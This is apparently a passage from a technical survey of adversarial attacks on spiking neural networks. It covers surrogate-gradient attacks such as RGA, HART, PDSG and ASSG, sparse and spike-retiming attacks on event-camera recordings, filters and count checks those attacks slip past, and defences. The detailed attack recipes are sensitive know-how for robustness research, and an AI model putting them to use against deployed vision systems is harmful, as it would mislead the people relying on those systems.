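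The Rate Gradient Approximation attack, RGA, therefore replaces each neuron's spikes with their average over time, r, and its inputs with their average, I. Backpropagation then passes through each layer once instead of once per time step:

∂L/∂rⱼ = Σ ∂L/∂rᵢ · ∂rᵢ/∂Iᵢ · wᵢⱼ

The sum runs over the neurons i that neuron j feeds. The only unknown factor is ∂r/∂I, which says how much faster a neuron fires when its input rises. For a leaky neuron with a constant input, the rate has a formula:

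r = 1 / ⌈log_τ((I − (1 − τ)V) / I)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of steps. With τ = 0.9, a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.2, the logarithm is 6.6, so the neuron fires every seventh step. Raising the input to 0.21 lowers the logarithm to 6.1, which still rounds up to seven. Below an input of 0.1, the neuron never fires. The curve is a staircase, so its true slope is again zero almost everywhere.

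Bu and colleagues replace the staircase with two straight lines. With their settings and the same neuron, the slope is 0.2 for inputs up to 0.1, about 0.52 from there to 2, and zero above 2. They extend the second line past the threshold because a real neuron's input varies, so many neurons with a high average input still don't fire at every step.

On an undefended VGG-11 with direct coding and no leak, one FGSM step at 8/255 fooled the network on 93.7% of images with RGA and 86.3% with ordinary backpropagation through time. These rates count only images the network classified correctly before the attack. Its clean accuracy corresponds to 9,306 of 10,000 images, and the unrounded 86.3% figure, 86.2777%, matches 8,029 of those 9,306. With five steps of PGD, the rates were 99.8% and 99.5%, so RGA's advantage on this network was mostly that it needed fewer steps.

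RGA also lets the attacker run the network for more time steps than its designers intended, which gives a better estimate of each firing rate. Doubling the time steps during the attack, but not during testing, raised FGSM's success rate on a Poisson-coded network from 58.0% to 60.5%.

### Adding the timing back

A firing rate leaves something out, however. Hao, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Threaten Spiking Neural Networks through Combining Rate and Temporal Information*, point out that the same average input can produce different firing rates. The neuron with τ = 0.5 and a threshold of 1 shows this over four steps with an average input of 0.6:

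| Inputs | Potentials before any reset | Spikes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.9, 1.05, 0.6 | 1 |
| 1.2, 0, 1.2, 0 | 1.2, 0, 1.2, 0 | 2 |
| 0.95, 0.5, 0.5, 0.45 | 0.95, 0.975, 0.988, 0.944 | 0 |

RGA gives all three cases the same slope. HART, an attack by Hao and colleagues, combines rate and timing information and lets the attacker adjust the balance between them. The best balance differs between networks because the amount of timing information a network keeps depends on its leak, its number of time steps and whether its input is a still image or event data.

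The combination helps against defended networks. Lun and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using PGD at 8/255. With the training surrogate, the attack made the network misclassify 28.2% of the images it had originally classified correctly. The rate was 46.5% with RGA and 59.6% with HART.

### Fitting the surrogate to the network

RGA and HART use the same surrogate curves for every target. Lun and colleagues instead set the surrogate's width from the target's own membrane potentials, a method they called the potential-dependent surrogate gradient (PDSG).

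Their derivation starts with a small experiment on one neuron. Push its potential up by a random amount, then down by the same amount, and check whether the two outputs differ. They differ only if the push is larger than the neuron's distance from the threshold. If the pushes follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average slope measured this way is itself a bell curve:

g(u) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(u − V)² / (2σ²))

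PDSG sets σ to the standard deviation of the neurons' potentials as the network runs. When potentials vary widely, a change to the image can plausibly shift a neuron's potential by a large amount, so neurons far from their thresholds should contribute to the gradient. For a neuron 0.5 below its threshold, the slope is 0.48 when σ is 0.5 and about 0.00001 when σ is 0.1.

Far fewer than half the neurons fire at a typical step, so most potentials lie below the threshold. If the curve were centred on the threshold, most of the gradient would come from silent neurons, and the attack would concentrate on making them fire. Lun and colleagues correct for this by moving the centre up by 0.5σ.

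With this curve, FGSM at 8/255 fooled about 80% to 85% of correctly classified images on six versions of ResNet-18, each trained with a different surrogate. With the arctangent, it fooled 59% to 69%. On the adversarially trained network, PGD's success rate was 62.2% with PDSG, slightly higher than with HART. The same paper adapts PDSG to sparse attacks on event data.

### Trying several surrogates at every step

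Xu and colleagues instead used a set of surrogates. At each step, their Mixed Dynamic Spiking Estimation attack computes a gradient with every curve in the set, takes a trial step with each and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The attack measures the loss on the real network, so it rejects a step based on a misleading gradient if another curve gives a better one. Each additional curve requires another backward pass and another trial. Picking the best single step can also miss a direction that would raise the loss more over several steps.

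The attack can target several networks at once by using a weighted sum of their gradients and adjusting the weights as it runs. Xu and colleagues wanted to target several networks because adversarial examples often fail to transfer between spiking networks and other types. Only 8.1% of the examples made on a vision transformer, a kind of image classifier built without convolutions, fooled one spiking ResNet. Spiking networks converted from ordinary ones are an exception; one misclassified 99.1% of the examples made on an ordinary ResNet.

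The mixed attack fooled both networks in a pair of adversarially trained spiking networks up to three times as often as APGD did. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of switching surrogates, because APGD attacked one network at a time while the mixed attack used gradients from both. Xu and colleagues also tried several sets of surrogates for each attack and reported the best result.

### A different sharpness for every neuron

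PDSG fits one curve to a whole group of potentials. But some neurons stay close to their thresholds throughout an attack while others stay far away, depending on the image. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Adaptive Sharpness Surrogate Gradient (ASSG), which gives each neuron its own curve for each time step and each image, and updates it as the attack proceeds.

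Their curves all have an area of 1, never rise with distance from the threshold, and have a sharpness α. The arctangent version is

g(x) = α / (2 · (1 + (παx/2)²))

where x is the potential minus the threshold. A large α makes the curve tall and narrow, close to the true derivative of a step, but leaves almost no gradient for neurons further out. A small α lets the gradient through everywhere and makes it less accurate.

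To measure the loss of gradient, Wang and colleagues define the vanishing degree G(x) as the area under the curve between −|x| and |x|. It is 0 for a neuron exactly at its threshold and approaches 1 for one far away. The true derivative of the step has G = 1 at every distance above zero. For the arctangent,

G(x) = (2/π) · arctan(πα|x|/2)

The attacker wants the sharpest curve that keeps the average of G below a chosen limit A. Averaging G over every distance a neuron might have would be awkward, but the shape of G provides a shortcut. Because g never rises with distance, G climbs steeply at first and then flattens out. For any curve that bends this way, the average of its values is at most its value at the average point, a rule known as Jensen's inequality. It is therefore enough to set G to A at the neuron's average distance, which gives

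α = (2/π) · tan(πA/2) / (average of |x|)

For A = 0.87, the tangent is 4.83, so α is 3.07 divided by the average distance. A neuron that is 0.5 from its threshold on average gets a sharpness of about 6.1, and one that averages 0.05 gets about 61. If the first neuron spends half its time at a distance of 0.1 and half at 0.9, its values of G are 0.49 and 0.93, which average 0.71, below the limit of 0.87. In a network that Wang and colleagues examined, the values of G clustered around 0.867 with this limit but spread widely with a single fixed sharpness.

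The attacker doesn't know the average distance in advance, so ASSG estimates it during the attack. At step k, with the current distance |xₖ|, it updates two running averages:

Mₖ = 0.9 · Mₖ₋₁ + 0.1 · |xₖ|

Dₖ = 0.9 · Dₖ₋₁ + 0.1 · | |xₖ| − Mₖ |

α = ω / (Mₖ + 1.5 · Dₖ)

Here M estimates the average distance, D estimates how much that distance fluctuates, and ω is (2/π) · tan(πA/2), or 3.07 in the example. The D term flattens the curve for neurons whose distance keeps changing. Because M starts at 1 and D at 0, a neuron that stays 0.2 from its threshold has an α of only 3.0 after the first step and 3.4 after the tenth, but 13 after the fiftieth, and α eventually approaches 15.4. This slow start may help explain why the loss at first rose faster with HART or the training surrogate than with ASSG, which overtook them later.

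### Steps for an unreliable gradient

Wang and colleagues found that PGD and APGD hadn't fully converged after hundreds of steps, even with the better gradient. They attribute this to a very uneven loss surface. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel whose gradient changes sign at every step moves back and forth by the full step size.

Their replacement, Stable Adaptive PGD or SA-PGD, keeps a decaying sum m of past gradients and a decaying sum v of their squares, both computed pixel by pixel. Each new gradient enters m after division by the sum of its absolute values, and its square enters v in the same way. The update is

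xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + clip(η · m/√v, −η, η))

where η is the current step size, which shrinks by the same rule as in APGD. At each step, the old m counts half and the old v counts 80%. If a pixel's gradient always has the same size, it moves three times as far per step when the sign stays constant as when the sign alternates, until the clipping limit applies. The clipping stops any pixel from moving by more than η at once. A version without it did well over a few steps but fell behind APGD in longer attacks.

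### How much each part contributes

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on a spiking ResNet-19 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. The network ran for four time steps and had a clean accuracy of 78.7%. All attacks used an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 100 steps.

| Gradient | Success with APGD | Success with SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| RGA | 63.9% | 65.1% |
| PDSG | 69.3% | 68.8% |
| Training surrogate | 75.4% | 75.1% |
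| HART | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| ASSG, arctangent | 84.1% | 88.4% |

Wang and colleagues don't define their success rate, but it appears to be the share of all test images that are misclassified after the attack. Every rate on CIFAR10-DVS is a multiple of 0.1%, as expected if the denominator is 1,000 test images, whereas counting only the correctly classified images would give less regular figures. If so, robust accuracy under SA-PGD is 24.9% with the training surrogate and 11.6% with ASSG. The success rates also include images that were misclassified before the attack, so they aren't comparable with those of Xu, Bu or Lun and their colleagues.

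A much simpler attack uses one fixed sharpness for the whole network, chosen by search. It achieves part of ASSG's gain over the training surrogate. With the triangular curve used in training, the search raised SA-PGD's success rate from 75.1% to 81.1%, and ASSG raised it to 89.5%, so adapting the curve to each neuron accounts for more than half the gain. With an arctangent curve, the fixed sharpness reached 84.0%, which is 8.9 of the 13.3 points that ASSG gained with that curve, but this improvement comes from changing the curve's shape as well as its sharpness.

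| Shape | One tuned sharpness | ASSG |
|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 84.0% | 88.4% |
| Sigmoid | 81.9% | 89.3% |
| Bell curve | 81.3% | 89.5% |
| Triangle | 81.1% | 89.5% |
| Rectangle | 77.9% | 86.8% |

All five shapes perform similarly once the sharpness is right. The large differences that Xu and colleagues measured may therefore have been due more to the width of each curve than to its shape, although they attacked different networks.

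RGA and PDSG did worse here than the training surrogate, although both had beaten it in most of the tests in their own papers. Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the short attacks in the earlier comparisons, which used only about ten steps of PGD and so favoured gradients that raise the loss quickly at first.

The 88.4% success rate is probably still an underestimate. Success was still rising after 1,000 steps, and a heavier weight on the fluctuation term D raised it to 89.3%. ASSG needs modestly more computing time than the alternatives. On one A100 graphics processor, 100 steps on 256 images took 15.4 seconds with ASSG, 11.3 with the training surrogate and 8.0 with RGA. The attack is much stronger than the usual five to ten steps of PGD, which suggests that earlier tests overrated some defences.

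### Other neurons and random input

ASSG needs only a neuron's distance from its threshold, so it works on neurons that don't follow the leaky model. The parallel spiking neuron is one of these. It has no reset, and its potential at each step is a learned mixture of the inputs from all steps. RGA can't be applied to it. The table shows success rates for SA-PGD on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in their neurons or input coding:

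| Network | Clean accuracy | HART | Training surrogate | ASSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky neurons | 78.7% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 88.4% |
| Neurons without a leak | 77.2% | 65.2% | 76.5% | 90.5% |
| Parallel spiking neurons | 77.4% | 43.4% | 78.6% | 98.6% |
| Leaky neurons, Poisson coding | 71.8% | 63.6% | 60.6% | 62.8% |

The network with parallel neurons has 56.6% robust accuracy under HART, by far the highest in the table, if the attack success rate is calculated over all test images, but its 1.4% under ASSG is the lowest. HART fails here because it derives its gradient from the behaviour of a leaky neuron, which doesn't match that of the parallel neurons.

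With Poisson coding, HART stays ahead of ASSG by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100. Every method does worse than with direct coding, and the choice of gradient matters much less. For these networks, Wang and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and ran 50 steps instead of 100. Ten may be too few, since *DRIFT* found that a randomized defence for ordinary networks kept losing accuracy as the number of gradients per step increased up to 20.

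Bu and colleagues' results give another reason to doubt the apparent robustness of Poisson coding. With RGA, one FGSM step fooled 58.0% of the images their Poisson-coded VGG-11 had classified correctly, while five PGD steps fooled 57.1%. With ordinary backpropagation through time, the figures were 55.0% and 51.9%. PGD's weaker results suggest gradient masking, so the random coding probably kept PGD from finding some adversarial examples.

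## Attacks on event-camera input and on spike timing

PGD and its relatives change many pixels by small amounts. Recordings from event cameras often can't be changed this way, because every value the network receives is either 0 or 1. The attacker instead has to choose which events to add, delete or move, and a few hundred such changes are often enough for the attack to succeed.

### From a stream of events to a grid

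Each event from an event camera has a polarity, which records whether the pixel became brighter or darker. Counting the events of each polarity at each pixel in each time bin gives an integer grid, and capping every count at 1 makes the grid binary. According to *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, most neuromorphic processors accept only binary input. With ten time bins, as in most of the experiments below, a grid with 128 × 128 pixels and two polarities has 327,680 entries.

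Attackers usually treat an integer grid like an image and run FGSM or PGD on it, which can leave fractional counts that no camera would record. This doesn't work on a binary grid. If the gradient at one entry is +0.03, more activity there would increase the loss, but adding the gradient to a 0 gives 0.03, which isn't a valid spike and rounds back to 0. Adding only the gradient's sign gives a valid 1, but if the entry was already 1, the result is 2. Each entry can change in only one direction, and the gradient often points in the other. The gradient is also only a rough guide to the effect of a flip, because it describes an infinitesimal change, while a flip from 0 to 1 is the largest change possible.

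### Adding and deleting events

DVS-Attacks (Alberto Marchisio and colleagues, 2021) presented early methods that search an event recording for changes that make the network misclassify it. Without a gradient, testing each entry of a large grid once would take 327,680 runs of the network, so later attacks use the gradient to choose which changes to test.

In *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2020) converted the gradient into a form that fits a binary grid. Their method scales the sizes of the gradients to between 0 and 1 and keeps each gradient with a probability equal to its scaled size. It then replaces the kept gradients with their signs and drops any change that would produce −1 or 2. For example, if four entries have the values 0, 1, 0 and 1 and scaled gradients of +0.9, +0.4, −0.2 and −0.7, the attack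 adds an event at the first entry with a probability of 0.9 and deletes the event at the fourth with a probability of 0.7. The second and third entries stay as they are because changing them in the direction of their gradients would produce 2 and −1. The attack repeats this process for up to 25 rounds.

Sometimes the whole gradient is zero. For a network trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, this happened in the first round on 256 of 500 recordings from N-MNIST, a version of MNIST recorded with an event camera. When the gradient is zero, the attack flips each entry of the input with a small probability to find an input with a nonzero gradient. Liang and colleagues recommend a probability of 0.05.

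The attack fooled networks trained with cross-entropy on 90% of correctly classified N-MNIST recordings and on all those from CIFAR10-DVS. Targeted attacks, which try to force a particular wrong answer, succeeded only 17% of the time on N-MNIST. Liang and colleagues suspected that too many neurons were firing in the second-to-last layer, so they raised that layer's threshold while computing the attack and then tested the examples on the unaltered network. Untargeted success rose to almost 100%. The original attack had therefore missed adversarial examples that existed, as had attacks on binarized networks before their logits were scaled.

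Julian Büchel and colleagues published SpikeFool in 2022 and also tested it on a neuromorphic chip. The attack is designed to change as few entries as possible. It temporarily lets entries take fractional values, repeatedly solves a linear approximation of the problem, and rounds the result back to whole events. GSAttack (2024) changes the raw events before binning and uses the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation of a random choice, to get a gradient.

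The sparse dynamic attack by Lun and colleagues tests each candidate before using it. Its loss is the lead of the correct class over its strongest competitor, which the attack tries to reduce to zero. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient and keep only entries whose one possible change should reduce the lead.
2. Select the entries with the largest gradients: 10 in the first round, 20 in the second, and so on.
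3. Flip each of these alone and run the network to measure how much the lead really changes.
4. Apply all the flips that reduced it.

The rounds continue until the network gives a wrong answer. The attack then tries to undo unnecessary flips, starting with those that had the smallest measured effect. For example, if there are five flips and the network is still wrong without the weakest two but right without the weakest three, the attack keeps the strongest three. A binary search quickly finds how many flips the attack can undo.

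Lun and colleagues ran all four gradient-based attacks on 100 correctly classified recordings per dataset, with no limit on the number of changed entries. DVS-Gesture contains recordings of people making eleven kinds of gesture. The medians include only successful attacks.

| Attack | N-MNIST: success, median entries changed | DVS-Gesture: success, median | CIFAR10-DVS: success, median |
|---|---|---|---|
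| Spike-compatible gradient | 91%, 1,162 | 100%, 7,587 | 100%, 2,191 |
| SpikeFool | 97%, 356 | 69%, 1,908 | 100%, 491 |
| GSAttack | 91%, 2,905 | 71%, 8,522 | 65%, 8,741 |
| Sparse dynamic attack | 100%, 171 | 100%, 770 | 100%, 303 |

When limited to changing 800 entries, about 0.24% of the larger grids, the sparse dynamic attack succeeded on 82% of CIFAR10-DVS recordings and 52% of DVS-Gesture recordings. On CIFAR10-DVS, selecting entries by gradient size alone gave a median of 450 changes. Testing the candidate flips lowered the median to about 390, and undoing the weakest flips lowered it to about 350. The rest of the improvement came from the surrogate gradient that Lun and colleagues fit to each network.

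Finer time bins made the attack harder. On CIFAR10-DVS, the attack required a median of 87 changes with five bins and 2,570 with twenty. With twenty bins, it also failed on 11% of recordings.

### Moving spikes without changing their number

Yu and colleagues restricted the attacker much further. Their 2026 spike-retiming attack can only move existing spikes to other time bins, keeping each spike's pixel and polarity. The attacker moves spike i from bin sᵢ to bin sᵢ + δᵢ, where δᵢ is an integer and the new bin must lie within the recording. No two spikes with the same pixel and polarity may end up in the same bin. On integer grids, all events in an entry move together as one packet under the same rules.

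Three budgets limit the moves:

- Jitter per spike: no |δᵢ| may exceed ε.
- Total delay: the sum of all |δᵢ| may not exceed ε.
- Spikes touched: at most ε of the δᵢ may differ from zero.

With a jitter budget of one bin, an attacker can still move every spike in the recording by at most one bin. A budget on the number of spikes moved restricts the attacker to a few spikes, but each can be shifted to any time in the recording.

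Whole-number moves have no gradient, so the attack gives each spike a score for every bin it could occupy and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Consider one pixel and polarity with six bins and spikes in bins 2, 3 and 6, written 0 1 1 0 0 1. After some rounds, the probabilities might be:

| Spike now in | Probability of staying | Probability of moving |
|---|---|---|
| Bin 2 | 0.1 | to bin 3: 0.6; to bin 1: 0.3 |
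| Bin 3 | 0.3 | to bin 4: 0.5; to bin 5: 0.2 |
| Bin 6 | 0.6 | to bin 5: 0.4 |

The soft retiming spreads each spike over its possible bins. Bin 3, for example, gets 0.6 from the first spike and 0.3 from the second. The line becomes 0.3, 0.1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, which still sums to three spikes. These values change smoothly with the scores, so they have a useful gradient, but they aren't a valid binary input.

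The strict projection builds a valid input by trying the possible moves once, from most to least probable. Moving the first spike to bin 3 is the most probable, at 0.6, but the projection rejects it because another spike is still there. It then moves the second spike to bin 4, the third to bin 5 and the first to bin 1. The result is 1 0 0 1 1 0, with a largest jitter of 1, a total delay of 3 and three spikes moved. If the attacker may move only one spike, the projection stops after the first accepted move, and the result is 0 1 0 1 0 1.

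Moving that one spike can stop a neuron from firing. Suppose each spike adds 0.7 to the neuron's potential, the potential halves at each time step, and the threshold is 1. In the original line, the potential reaches 0.7 in bin 2 and 1.05 in bin 3, so the neuron fires. If the second spike arrives one bin later, the potential peaks at 0.92 and the neuron never fires, although it still receives three spikes.

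In each round, the forward pass runs the network on the strictly projected spikes, and the backward pass uses the gradient of the soft retiming, as in a straight-through estimator but for time shifts. PGD then updates the scores. The attack runs for 20 rounds with a jitter budget and 40 with either of the other two budgets. Its objective also includes a penalty for soft retimings that put more than one expected spike in a bin or exceed the budget, since the projection would have to discard many of those moves.

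Using the soft retiming in both the forward and backward passes weakened the attack, as Athalye and colleagues had found for other smooth approximations. On binary DVS-Gesture grids with a total delay of 8,000 bins, the attack's success rate fell from 98.5% to 84.3%. Without the budget penalty, it fell to 76.6%.

### Results on binary grids

The table gives the share of originally correctly classified recordings that each network misclassified after the retiming attack. The three budgets limit how many spikes the attack can retime: 200, 300 and 400 for N-MNIST, and 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 for the other datasets. VGGSNN is a spiking version of VGG, and SpikingResformer combines a ResNet with a transformer.

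| Dataset and network | Jitter of 1 bin | Low touched budget | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST, small convolutional network | 100% | 13.0% | 53.1% | 98.5% |
| N-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 100% | 78.9% | 100% | 100% |
| N-MNIST, VGGSNN | 98.9% | 18.3% | 81.8% | 99.8% |
| DVS-Gesture, ResNet-18 | 98.9% | 27.7% | 67.9% | 98.5% |
| DVS-Gesture, VGGSNN | 96.4% | 55.8% | 87.2% | 98.9% |
| DVS-Gesture, SpikingResformer | 92.1% | 43.8% | 90.9% | 99.2% |
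| CIFAR10-DVS, ResNet-18 | 100% | 26.0% | 42.0% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, VGGSNN | 100% | 25.0% | 46.0% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, SpikingResformer | 100% | 52.0% | 92.0% | 100% |

Yu and colleagues report attack success above 90% on DVS-Gesture while changing fewer than 2% of spikes, but this holds only for SpikingResformer at the 2,000-spike budget. They put 4,000 spikes at 2.45% of a recording, so 2,000 is about 1.2%. Against the other two networks, success exceeded 90% only at the 4,000-spike budget. On N-MNIST, where recordings contain far fewer spikes, the highest budget is 14.2% of a recording's spikes.

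Dividing the recording into more bins again made the attack harder. Retiming 4,000 spikes fooled VGGSNN on 98.9% of DVS-Gesture recordings with ten bins, but on 13.3% with forty. The recordings made to fool VGGSNN with ten bins and 4,000 retimed spikes also fooled ResNet-18 in 81.0% of cases and SpikingResformer in 55.4%.

Yu and colleagues then compared retiming with SpikeFool and the sparse dynamic attack at equal budgets:

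| Dataset, network and budget | Retiming | SpikeFool | Sparse dynamic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST, small convolutional network, 300 | 53.1% | 92.2% | 93.4% |
| N-MNIST, ResNet-18, 300 | 100% | 37.1% | 92.2% |
| DVS-Gesture, ResNet-18, 2,000 | 67.9% | 34.3% | 82.4% |
| DVS-Gesture, VGGSNN, 2,000 | 87.2% | 18.9% | 67.1% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, ResNet-18, 2,000 | 42.0% | 83.0% | 91.0% |

The budgets aren't quite equal, however, because moving one spike changes up to two grid entries, the one it leaves and the one it lands in, while the other attacks' budgets count each changed entry. A fairer comparison for 1,000 retimed spikes is therefore 2,000 added or deleted events. At those budgets, retiming fooled VGGSNN on 55.8% of DVS-Gesture recordings, and the sparse dynamic attack fooled it on 67.1%. At twice those budgets the two were about level, at 87.2% and 85.0%, even though retiming can't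 create events.

### Are integer grids harder to attack?

Integer grids resisted retiming better in most tests. These are the success rates against VGGSNN on DVS-Gesture:

| Budget | Binary grid | Integer grid |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter of 1 bin | 96.4% | 65.9% |
| Jitter of 3 bins | 100% | 85.0% |
| Total delay of 8,000 bins | 98.5% | 55.0% |
| 4,000 spikes or packets touched | 98.9% | 67.4% |

An attacker on the integer grid even has an advantage, since one move can shift several events. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to what each grid records. A binary grid records only whether a bin contains any events, so a small shift switches entries fully on or off. An integer grid records counts, which usually change more gradually from one bin to the next. Counts also make the sums inside the network vary more, and normalization divides by this larger spread, so the same shift has a smaller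 effect.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that some of this resistance comes from a weak attack. On N-MNIST, Yu and colleagues attacked six networks jointly, three spiking and three conventional. Against VGGSNN with integer grids and a budget of 300 packets touched, the attack on that network alone succeeded on 11.2% of recordings, while the joint attack succeeded on 97.6%. With a jitter of one bin, the success rates were 46.3% and 99.8%.

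An attack that only has to fool one network should do at least as well as one that has to fool six, so the single-network attack missed many retimings that would have worked. Averaging the loss over several networks may have given the search a better direction than VGGSNN's own gradient did. Yu and colleagues don't report a joint attack on DVS-Gesture, so the integer results there may also overstate the network's robustness.

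### Training on retimed spikes

Yu and colleagues trained VGGSNN on retimed DVS-Gesture recordings to make it more robust. To save time, they used the soft retiming during the attack and applied the strict projection only at the end. The table shows accuracy over all test recordings. The robust accuracies without a defence follow from the clean accuracies and success rates above.

| Grid and training | No attack | Jitter of 1 bin | Total delay of 8,000 | 4,000 touched |
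|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, no defence | 95.1% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Binary, trained on delay of 8,000 | 48.3% | 9.4% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Binary, trained on 4,000 touched | 22.6% | 5.9% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Integer, no defence | 94.8% | 32.3% | 42.7% | 30.9% |
| Integer, trained on delay of 8,000 | 68.8% | 40.6% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| Integer, trained on 4,000 touched | 72.2% | 41.0% | 51.4% | 51.4% |

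On binary grids, defensive training reduced clean accuracy by about half or more and left robust accuracy below 10%. Random guessing among the eleven gestures would score about 9%. Results on integer grids were better, but clean accuracy still fell by more than 20 percentage points. Under a small attack, with a total delay of 2,000 bins, the two trained integer networks had 65% and 67% accuracy, compared with about 81% for the undefended one.

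Ordinary adversarial training, which changes values instead of times, also gave some protection against retiming. The version with the best clean accuracy (77.8%) was trained on flipped entries. Its robust accuracy averaged about 49% over nine retiming budgets, compared with 55% for the network trained on a delay of 8,000. Training on all three kinds of retiming budget at once did not help. Two integer networks trained this way had clean accuracies of 37.5% and 16.0%.

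### Would filters or count checks notice?

Retiming leaves the number of events at each pixel and polarity unchanged, so a check on these totals can't detect it. It can change the number of events in each time bin, although Yu and colleagues write that the attack changes no frame-wise rate statistics. In the worked example, a spike moves from bin 3 to bin 4, which changes both counts. A monitor that counts events in each bin could therefore detect a difference if the moves don't balance out, though a few thousand moves among more than 100,000 spikes might not stand out from normal variation.

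Three simple noise filters were tested on binary DVS-Gesture grids with VGGSNN. One drops events that follow too soon after another at the same pixel. The other two average each grid entry with its neighbours, one in time and the other in space. Dropping such events with a probability of 0.2 lowered clean accuracy from 95.1% to 49.0%, yet retiming 4,000 spikes still succeeded on 87.2% of the recordings the network classified correctly. Smoothing every recording in time lowered clean accuracy to 56.3%, with retiming succeeding on 68.5% and the sparse dynamic attack on 30.2%. Smoothing every recording in space nearly stopped both attacks but lowered clean accuracy to 22.9%.

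Filters are therefore better at undoing the addition and deletion of events than changes to their timing. Training the network on filtered recordings could recover some of the lost clean accuracy, since it seems to have been trained on unfiltered ones.

### What an attacker could change

Retiming shifts spikes by so much that it is doubtful the attack is realistic. Yu and colleagues present it as realistic because event cameras have timing noise and readout delays. With ten equal bins, however, moving a spike by one bin shifts it by about a tenth of the recording. Even the 5-millisecond bins that Liang and colleagues used for N-MNIST are more than 300 times as long as the 15-microsecond latency that Lichtsteiner, Posch and Delbruck reported for an event camera in 2008. Ordinary jitter can move an event into the next bin if the event occurs close to the boundary, but an attacker can move any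 event in the bin.

Someone who controls only the scene would struggle to carry out any of these attacks exactly. A flickering light or a moving pattern could add events, but it would affect groups of pixels, and the attacker would have to predict how each pixel responds. Delaying one pixel's event without affecting its neighbours would be harder still. Many of the retimed spikes in the published examples lie in the background, away from the moving hands and arms, so an attacker might be able to work there, though the experiments don't test this.

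A more plausible route is to control the sensor's firmware or its link to the processor, which would let the attacker rewrite timestamps directly. But the attacker could then also add and delete events or replace the whole recording, so retiming would mainly be useful for getting past a check on event counts.

These methods are also harder to use on a live stream, because they start from a complete recording and run the network many times before choosing which events to change. An attacker intercepting a live stream can delay an event, but can move it to an earlier bin only by delaying everything else. The DVS-Gesture attacks tended to move events for brightening pixels later and events for darkening pixels earlier, so an attacker would have to buffer the stream to reproduce them. A system that compares the arrival of events with its own clock might detect that delay even if every count is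 correct.

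## Whether spiking networks are more robust than standard ones

Early studies described spiking networks as inherently robust to adversarial examples. Most of their evidence came from attacks with a single surrogate gradient, usually the one used in training. When researchers attacked matched networks with several surrogates, the advantage mostly disappeared, and in most comparisons the standard network was more robust.

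### The case for inherent robustness

Saima Sharmin and colleagues made the best-known case for greater robustness in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2020). They reported that spiking networks kept more accuracy under attack than standard networks of the same design, especially under black-box attacks. They linked this to leaky neurons, few time steps and random input coding. Sparse firing is another common explanation.

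The argument for the leak is that it removes part of any disturbance. A change of 0.05 per step adds 0.4 to a neuron's potential over eight steps without a leak, but only about 0.1 if half the potential leaks away at each step. Using two steps instead of eight also limits the total to 0.1. But both measures shrink the ordinary signal too, and if training compensates with larger weights or lower thresholds, the disturbance regains its effect.

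Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, measured how leaky neurons and the number of time steps affect robustness on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD and an L∞ budget of 4/255. Switching to leaky neurons lowered the robust accuracy of their own network from 17.82% to 16.25%, and that of a network trained with an earlier defence from 16.63% to 11.37%. This is weak evidence against the leak, since only 1% of the potential leaked away per time step and the neurons also reset differently. The evidence on time steps is clearer, and it contradicts what the early work suggested. Increasing them from 8 to 30 raised robust accuracy from 16.25% to 19.67%.

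Random input coding can hide a small change to one input, but not coordinated changes to all of them. Suppose all 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image have a brightness of 0.7, and each fires with probability 0.7 at each of eight steps. Each input then produces 5.6 spikes on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3. Brightening one by 8/255 adds an average of 0.25 spikes. But if an attacker changes every input by this amount in the harmful direction, a neuron that sums them with weights of ±1 receives a shift of about 771, while the standard deviation of the sum is about 72.

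In the TinyImageNet tests, a network with random coding and no adversarial training kept 11.88% accuracy, compared with 0.05% for an undefended network with direct coding. Some of this difference may come from the randomly coded network's special normalization, which treats each time step separately. The attack also averaged only two gradients at each of its own steps, which is probably too few for a randomized network.

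Sparse firing doesn't prevent adversarial examples by itself. In an undefended VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, neurons fired only 7.58% of the times they could have, yet 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced accuracy to zero. In an adversarially trained version, the firing rate was 6.47% and accuracy under the same attack was 13.18%. The undefended network was much more robust to random image corruption, averaging 81.2% accuracy across fifteen types, including noise, blur and weather effects.

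### Building both networks from the same weights

A fair comparison needs a spiking and a standard network with the same design and similar training. Özdenizci and Legenstein came close to this by converting one into the other:

1. They trained a standard network adversarially, using ten steps of PGD with a budget of 2/255.
2. They copied its weights into a spiking network of the same shape, with a spiking neuron in place of each ordinary activation function.
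3. They ran 640 training images through the network for 100 time steps and set each layer's threshold near the top of the range of summed inputs, at the 99.7th percentile. They then multiplied the thresholds by 0.3 or 0.1, so that enough neurons would fire within eight steps.
4. They fine-tuned the weights and thresholds for 60 to 80 epochs on clean images and single-step adversarial examples.

The spiking network was no better than chance before the last step, because its normalization layers had not yet adapted to spikes. After one epoch of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, it already had 87.25% clean accuracy and 11.42% robust accuracy at 8/255. After 60 epochs, it had 92.14% and 13.18%.

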